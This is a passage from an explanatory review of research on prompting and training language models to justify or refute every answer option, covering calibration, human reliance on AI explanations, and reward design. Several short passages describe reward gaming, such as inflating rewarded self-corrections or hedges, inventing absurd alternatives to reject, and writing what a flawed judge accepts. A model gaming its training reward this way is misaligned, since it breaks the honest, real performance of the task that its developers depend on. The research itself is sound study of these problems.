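On CommonsenseQA, the method's AUROC is only 1.7 points higher than that of agreement among ordinary chains. That could easily be chance, because AUROC has a standard error of roughly two points with this many right and wrong answers. But seven prompts did about as well as 30 chains, and the leads on SNLI and HANS are much larger.

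In the fourth row, the final prompt had the same number of explanations, but the model had written them all as ordinary chains of thought, without an assigned option. AUROC fell to 78.7 on CommonsenseQA and from 69.9 to 53.7 on HANS, close to the 50 expected from chance. It also fell on the study's two other tests, both on the sentiment of reviews. Extra prompts and explanations therefore can't account for the benefit. Ordinary chains probably often support the same answer, so they give the model little reason to doubt it.

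In one example, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong method for repairing a torn shirt, with 70% confidence. After it also justified the other method, its confidence in the wrong one fell to 45%. A user could withhold answers whose confidence falls below a cutoff. When Li and colleagues withheld up to half of the answers this way, accuracy on the rest rose by about 10% to 30%.

A better AUROC didn't always come with better calibration. On CommonsenseQA, the method's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.009, compared with 0.049 for agreement among chains. On SNLI, the method was much better than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE was higher, at 0.157 compared with 0.043.

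The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers had ChatGPT rephrase the justification prompt three times, AUROC on HANS averaged 62.7, seven points below the original result and only 3.3 points above the 59.4 for agreement among ordinary chains.

### When the method does worse

With GLM-4, the CommonsenseQA result was reversed. Justifying every option gave an AUROC of 72.5, compared with 83.1 for agreement among just five ordinary chains. On HANS, justifying every option still did far better, at 82.0 against 66.4. Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal or report GLM-4's accuracy. If GLM-4 got very few CommonsenseQA questions wrong, the comparison on that dataset could be quite noisy.

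Even with GPT-3.5, the advantage on CommonsenseQA shrank when the researchers repeated the test on majority answers from ordinary chains of thought. Justifying every option scored 75.0, compared with 74.3 for agreement among the chains. Most current models reason before they answer, so this comparison is closer to how people use them than the one with direct answers.

Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro often failed at the first step, which was to justify a particular option. It tended to choose its own answer and explain that instead. Its final prompt could then contain several arguments for one option, much like the control with ordinary chains. A stronger model may follow the instruction but, as the previous section described, may have trouble arguing sincerely for an option it can tell is wrong.

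### Confidence that adds up to more than 100%

The final prompt in *Think Twice Before Trusting* covers all the options at once. Asking about each option separately reveals a different sign of doubt. An MMLU question has four options and exactly one is right, so the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether it does in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

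The researchers asked for confidence in each option separately, presenting it either as an answer proposed by the user or as one the model appeared to have already given. When added up across a question's options, confidence averaged between about 135% and 243% for answers from the user, depending on how the researchers asked for it, and between 198% and 315% for answers that appeared to be the model's own. GPT-5.2 also favored answers that appeared to be its own, with 8 to 22 points more confidence in them.

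Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking how likely that answer is to be right. The same bias could affect a model that argues for an option and then rates it in the same conversation, since the model would have written the argument itself. The experiment didn't include written arguments, so this is a guess.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, turned the excess into a correction. They suggest that a model with little knowledge of a subject is inclined to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. For example, it might give 60% confidence to a person having been born in 1980, and 60% again to 1990. Their method divides the confidence in an answer by the total over all the candidates, whenever that total is above 100%:

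corrected confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence)

Suppose a model is 80% confident that the water level stays the same when the ice melts, but also 60% confident that it rises, 40% that it falls and 20% that it rises and then falls. These add up to 200%, so its corrected confidence that the level stays the same is 80/200, or 40%. If the model is 80% confident in its answer to another question and its confidence in the other three options totals 20%, its corrected confidence stays at 80%. The correction marks the answer about the ice as less certain, even though both answers started at 80%.

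Wang and Stengel-Eskin used questions without printed options, so the model had to produce its own distractors. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence tended to be higher when its answer was wrong. The correction raised its AUROC from 81.7% to 85.3% and lowered its ECE from 0.240 to 0.171. Averaging the corrected score with agreement among several answers raised AUROC further, to 87.9%. Agreement alone stayed below that, even with 100 answers.

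These results use the model's internal probabilities of saying "yes" or "no", which many users can't access. The researchers also tried a version that used only percentages the model wrote, testing it with GPT-4.1 on a hard set of factual questions. Its AUROC was 60.7%, well below the 75.0% for agreement among ten answers.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin put each candidate answer in a separate prompt because a model that sees them together can simply adjust its percentages to add up to 100%, so the total doesn't show whether the model is unsure. Explaining every option in a single reply has the same weakness, since the verdicts may be consistent only because the model could see the earlier ones as it wrote.

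### Do people trust two-sided explanations too much?

A reader cannot see the model's probabilities and must judge the reasons themselves. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 online workers, who each judged 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool readers.

One group saw only the claims. Another saw a one-sided explanation from GPT-3.5, which gave a verdict and argued for it. A third group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The remaining groups saw Wikipedia passages, with or without the one-sided explanation. The table shows the readers' accuracy, split by whether the one-sided explanation reached the right verdict.

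| What readers saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, the one-sided explanation raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, but when it was wrong, readers did worse than chance. Showing both sides removed most of this misplaced trust and raised accuracy on those claims by 21 points. It also made readers somewhat less likely to trust GPT-3.5 when it was right, which lowered accuracy on those claims by 14 points.

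The better choice therefore depends on how often the model is right. If q is the share of right verdicts, two-sided explanations give higher accuracy when the gain on wrong verdicts outweighs the loss on right ones:

21 × (1 − q) > 14 × q

This holds when q is below 60%. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so the one-sided explanation did better overall, by about six points according to these figures. This threshold would be higher if wrongly trusting the model did more harm than wrongly doubting it, as it might in medicine.

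The two-sided version also left out GPT-3.5's verdict, so hiding the verdict may explain part of the difference. Si and colleagues didn't test one-sided explanations without a verdict, or two-sided ones with one.

In about 42% of their comments, readers said they had compared the strength of the two sides' arguments. In about 27%, they said they had noticed that both explanations supported the same answer, because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the side it was assigned. A weak or self-defeating argument can help the reader, but a model that argues better would offer fewer such clues. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third among baseball managers by number of wins. GPT-3.5's supporting explanation repeated that rank as fact, while the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who didn't know the answer could see that the explanations disagreed but couldn't tell which was right.

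Contradictions also helped readers spot wrong answers when explanations were one-sided. Among readers who reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation, about 41% relied on a contradiction within the explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, and that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce that reliance.

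### Two sides of a multiple-choice question

A reader who doubts an answer has an easier task with a true-or-false claim than with a four-option question, because rejecting a wrong verdict leaves only one alternative instead of three to choose from.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had about 100 people per group answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI system. The system was right on 65% of the questions, about as often as people working alone. Everyone who got advice saw the system's answer and confidence, and some also saw an expert-written argument for its top option or for each of its top two. Neither kind of explanation significantly raised accuracy. Arguments for both options made people less likely to follow the system when it was unsure, but didn't reliably help them find the right answer.

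Arguments also failed to help with long reading passages. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between the right option and a tempting distractor. Short quotations from the story, chosen to support each option, raised the workers' accuracy. Adding a written argument for each option increased the typical time from 54 to 57 seconds but did not raise accuracy further. A quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

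The writers of those arguments hadn't seen the opposing case, so they couldn't point out its flaws. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, but accuracy was still about the same as without any arguments. In these two experiments, two-sided arguments mostly added length. The quotations may have been more useful because readers could check them against the story.

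Telling readers about the model's doubts doesn't necessarily help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI system's verdict on a claim with explanations of the system's uncertainty. The researchers expected the uncertainty explanations to be more useful for deciding whether to agree with the system, but participants reported using both kinds about equally often. One participant found some of the AI's help "very contradictory and confused".

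### A newer study with reasons for every option

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit on LSAT questions. The researchers prompted ChatGPT-5 to explain each of the four options in one or two sentences, describing its content and how it related to the argument. This is close to a neutral analysis of every option. Eighty university students, split into four groups, each answered ten hard questions, chosen so that the model was right on six. All of them saw the model's answer. One group also saw the model's explanations, another saw explanations written by experts, and a third saw the model's confidence in each option.

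| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With AI explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With expert explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With confidence in each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI explanations both increased justified trust and reduced misplaced trust, unlike the two-sided explanations in the claims experiment. Only the students who saw them did better than the AI's own 60%. A plausible reason is that readers can use a neutral analysis to solve the question but have to resist an argument for a false option. However, the students still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected, and they trusted these explanations more than any other kind of help.

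The result needs repeating because the study had 20 students per group and only four wrong AI answers. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, so one is probably a copying error.

In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The explanations raised their confidence but left their accuracy at about 49%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal questions better. But the prompts also differed, because for the puzzles the model explained only the option it considered best. The better results on the LSAT could therefore come from the subject, the newer model or the reasons for every option. A group that saw an equally long explanation of only the chosen LSAT answer would help to separate these causes, but the study didn't include one.

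## Can models be trained to refute distractors?

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger suspected that models are bad at elimination because their training text contains few explanations of wrong answers. If so, training on more of these explanations should help. Developers can use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts such as refutations, or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Both have raised accuracy, but it is less clear that better refutations caused the improvement.

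### Imitating written refutations

In *See, Think, Learn*, Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2025) had models that accept images write their own training texts. The model describes a picture, reasons about a question and picks an option. A program discards the reply if the option is wrong. If it is right, the program prompts the model to explain why each distractor is wrong, one at a time, with the correct option given in the prompt. The researchers remove the correct option from these prompts, then train the model on its refutations and its reasons for the right options. The trained model writes a new set of texts, and the cycle runs six or seven times.

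The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on questions about language and about everyday situations.

| Training | Language | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| Reasons for the right option | 46.4% | 59.6% |
| The same, with picture descriptions | 48.3% | 64.6% |
| The same, plus refutations | 55.9% | 67.2% |

Adding refutations raised scores by 7.6 points on language and 2.6 on commonsense. Without them, the method did no better than STaR, an older way of training a model on its own reasoning, which scored 48.8% on language and 65.0% on commonsense. But the language scores are consistent with a test of only 211 questions, where the gain would be 16 more right answers and could be chance (z ≈ 1.6). The smaller gain on commonsense could even more easily be chance.

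The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of training data. A four-option question provides one reason for the right option and three refutations, so adding refutations can make the training set four times as large. Each refutation comes with its own description of the picture, which gives the model extra practice at interpreting images. A refutation may also repeat the right answer. In one printed example, the model has to explain why a polar bear is not camouflaged in a sandy desert, but the explanation starts with why the lizard is correct (its colouring blends in) and only then gets to the bear, which stands out. A fair control would add the same number of descriptions and reasons for the right option instead of refutations.

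The model knew the answer when it wrote all these refutations. This prevents it from rejecting the right option, but it has to give a reason for rejecting each distractor even when it doesn't know one. Sharma and colleagues criticise STaR for similarly revealing the answer when a model gets a question wrong and asking it to justify that answer, because the justification can look correct while the reasoning stays flawed. They try to avoid this by requesting refutations only for questions the model got right, assuming it understood them. Kawabata and Sugawara's results make that assumption doubtful, since models that chose the right option often couldn't identify what was wrong with a distractor. The procedure also stores the refutations without checking whether they are true.

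*From Knowledge to Inference* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach on a much larger scale. Its public health dataset, GlobalHealthAtlas, has about 142,000 multiple-choice questions in 17 languages. A language model receives each question with its answer and must explain why that answer is right and every other option is wrong, in at least 30, 45 or 60 words depending on difficulty. As with ECQA, a reader can work out the answer from the verdicts alone.

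A second prompt grades the question, the options, the answer and their support in the source text, but not the refutations. One question asks what counts as a "complete" smoking ban. According to the printed explanation, an option that allows smoking in ventilated areas is wrong because ventilation doesn't remove the harm of second-hand smoke. The claim about ventilation is true, but the question is about a definition, and the option is wrong because such a ban still lets people smoke in public places.

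Training Qwen3-8B on the whole dataset raised its accuracy on 1,000 of the multiple-choice questions from 85.4% to 87.3% (z ≈ 1.2). To find out what the refutations contributed, Yan and colleagues would have to train a second model on the same questions with explanations of the right option only.

### When training on reasons does harm

More explanation in the training data can also make a model worse. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once on answers alone and once on reasoning followed by the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer. These were ordinary chains of thought, not refutations of distractors. Training on reasoning lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, although it raised accuracy by more than 40 points on four sets of mathematics problems and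 also helped on the science questions of ARC.

The content of the reasoning seems to have caused the losses. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, the losses disappeared. They also read 100 replies in which the model trained on reasoning was wrong and the model trained on answers was right. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it did little more than repeat the question. Only two drew a conclusion that didn't match their reasoning. In one illogical reply, the model had to decide who wakes up late, given that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch television. It wrote that "the other person" wakes up late and chose Hunter.

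This could be a particular problem for refutations. A model that has learned to write a reason against every distractor has more chances to make a mistake on a question it could have answered immediately. If the question is easy, it may also have little to write about a distractor except that it is wrong.

Harder tasks benefited more from reasoning. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to their results that puts the break-even point at about 84% accuracy for the model trained on answers alone (the printed formula needs a minus sign to match their plot). Reasoning tended to help below that point and hurt above it. Some of this trend is unavoidable, because a model that already gets 95% right can gain at most 5 percentage points but can lose many more. The exact threshold probably doesn't carry over to newer models, but reasoning still hurt on some tasks when the researchers used other models of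 the time or had stronger ones, such as GPT-4o mini, write the reasoning.

Training on reasoning helped calibration more than accuracy. Models trained only on answers were often wrong with great confidence, measured by how often a model gave the same answer in ten attempts. Compared with training on answers alone, training on reasoning lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the harder ARC questions, ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.096.

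The two effects were closely linked:

reduction in ECE = 0.75 × gain in accuracy + 0.046

By this formula, accuracy could fall by about six points before calibration got worse. The link is partly arithmetic, because a model that gives the same answer every time always has 100% confidence, so its ECE equals its error rate and falls whenever accuracy rises. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that reasoning can undo some of the overconfidence that training on answers causes, but they do not show that the model has learned to recognise its own mistakes.

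Training on explanations written by people can also hurt a model's performance. When Sharma and colleagues trained the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B on human-written reasons, its accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 82.2% to 78.7%. Training it on its own reasons and refutations instead raised its accuracy to 84.3%. A model may learn more easily from text that resembles its own writing.

### Rewarding the way a model reaches its answer

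Reinforcement learning doesn't need example explanations, but it does need a score for each attempt. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, designed one for abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits a set of observations. During training, the model writes four replies to each prompt, and replies that score above the group's average become more likely. The score is

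reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For coverage, a judge model lists the details in the prompt and calculates the share that the reply connects to its explanation. Direction is 1 if the reply reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it does some of both.

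In one test question, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily, and the model must decide whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained on correctness alone chose the star, on the assumption that Brad had seen its reflection in the water. The model trained with the full reward rejected the star, as the researchers had hoped, because Brad would have been looking up at the sky if he had wished on one.

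The formula can also give a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. A right answer that connects none of the details and whose reasoning runs backwards gets 1/3, while a wrong answer with full marks for coverage and direction gets 2/3. This flaw doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy overall. Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,400 examples and tested them on 11 other tasks, including medical exam questions, murder mysteries and faulty computer code. Average accuracy was 7.4 points higher than before training and 2.7 points higher than after training on correctness alone.

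Models trained with the full reward beat those trained on correctness alone in all 44 combinations of model and task. But the 44 results come from only four pairs of trained models, and one lucky training run can affect all 11 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 44 independent results would be.

The largest gain was 30.8 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the murder mysteries. Nearly all of it came from training on correctness, which raised accuracy from 26.4% to 56.4%, and the full reward raised it to 57.2%. The original mysteries have two suspects each, so guessing would score about 50%, and many of the model's replies before training probably contained no readable answer. But practice with the answer format can't fully explain the gain, because the same model scored only 22.0% after reinforcement learning on general reasoning questions with the same format.

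### More eliminations, without a reward for them

The trained model also ruled out more alternatives, although the reward didn't include this. Salimi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, count several behaviours in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the average count of each behaviour per reply over ten tests.

| Behaviour | Before training | Correctness only | Full reward |
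|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out an alternative with a reason | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Exploring several explanations | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Correcting an error | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Hedging words and phrases | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

Eliminations rose by 0.50 per reply, of which training on correctness alone produced 0.18. The counting prompt requires a specific reason, so a dismissal such as "Option B is incorrect" doesn't count. But the reason doesn't have to be true, so the table can't show whether the extra refutations were valid. The counts also don't adjust for length. A reward for covering every detail probably makes replies longer, and a longer reply has more room for every behaviour in the table.

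The rise is still surprising, because the direction score penalises a common way to refute an option, which is to look for a contradiction, as the logic method LINA does. Gemini's instructions count this as elimination and give the pattern "If X were true, we would see Y, but we don't." A reply that reasons mainly in this way gets a direction score of zero. A reward meant to produce good refutations would need to allow this kind of reasoning.

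Salimi and colleagues considered rewarding other behaviours but rejected those that a model could easily inflate. A model rewarded for self-correction could write "Wait, that's wrong" without having made a mistake, and one rewarded for hedging could add "probably" to every sentence. They judged coverage and direction harder to fake and more relevant across all the training tasks. Rewarding the number of eliminations could have a similar weakness, because a model might invent absurd alternatives to reject.

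It isn't clear how much each part of the reward contributed. In the two models tested, adding either coverage or direction alone to the correctness reward raised average accuracy by about half a point at most. Adding both raised it by 2.2 points in one model and 3.5 in the other. Coverage and direction may reinforce each other, but differences between individual training runs could also produce this pattern.

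The researchers also trained these two models to imitate written reasoning for the same tasks. The models' average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Like the results from LLaMA-2, this suggests that a model can copy the form of an explanation without getting better at answering. But the reasoning came from another model and covered only 2,400 examples, so better reasoning or more examples might have helped.

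### Distractors that are too easy to reject

Most reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions bases the reward only on the chosen option. If the distractors are weak, a model can get that reward with poor reasoning. Suppose the ice question offered "the water turns green" and "the glass melts" instead of its real distractors. A model could choose "stay the same" without using any physics, and training would reinforce whatever it wrote before answering. If "rise" is an option, the mistaken idea that ice above the surface must add to the level leads to a wrong answer and no reward.

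Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward spurious if the model reasons badly but still picks the right option. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as a match with an answer key.) They model the chance that bad reasoning ends in the right answer as

(1 − λ) × s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model leans towards the right option despite its bad reasoning. Weak distractors make s larger. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, a four-option question rewards bad reasoning 42.5% of the time. Adding six options without changing s lowers this to 35%. Keeping four options but using distractors tempting enough to reduce s to 0.2 lowers it to 22.5%.

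To test the effect of weak distractors, Guo and colleagues cut the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro down to the right option and one distractor. They measured each distractor's strength by how often the model picked it when answering wrongly. They trained models on the shortened questions, then tested them on questions with all ten options.

| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
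|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Using the weakest distractor lowered scores by 3 to 7 points compared with a random one, while using the strongest raised them by less than one point. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for avoiding very weak distractors than for seeking out the hardest ones. With the weakest distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt and wrote shorter replies. This kind of training relies on differences in reward between attempts, so the model stops learning from a question once every attempt earns the same reward.

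Guo and colleagues then improved the distractors of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A language model proposed new distractors, and a program kept those that the model being trained chose more often than the old ones. They repeated this for seven rounds and tested the trained models on five medical datasets.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original questions | 40.9% | 49.5% |
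| Options removed, short answers | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Improved distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Better distractors raised scores by 1.7 and 2.5 points over the original questions. They also worked better than removing the options, which some developers do to prevent guessing. The models didn't need outside help to write the new distractors, and Llama's average rose to 52.5% when it wrote its own.

The improved distractors also reduced spurious rewards, which go to replies that reach the right answer despite bad reasoning. In a sample of replies that DeepSeek-V3.1 judged and people then checked, the share of such replies fell from 26% to 11%.

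When a program searches for tempting distractors, the most tempting one may actually be correct. While improving 5,000 questions, the program caught 652 proposed distractors that meant the same as the right answer, such as "Vitamin B1" where the answer was thiamine. If it missed one, training would penalize the model for a correct answer. Asking for refutations would do more harm, because the model would also have to invent a reason against a correct option.

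Stronger distractors make it harder to succeed without reasoning, but the reward still doesn't depend on the refutations, so a model can learn to avoid a tempting option without learning to explain what is wrong with it. Rewarding valid refutations directly would require a judge that can recognise them, and the judge of the Spanish medical explanations rejected some sound reasons because of a negation. A model trained with such a judge would learn to write what the judge accepts, even where the judge is wrong. Even a valid refutation might not be the model's actual reason for rejecting the option. Making the two match would need separate training of the kind Hase and Potts tried.
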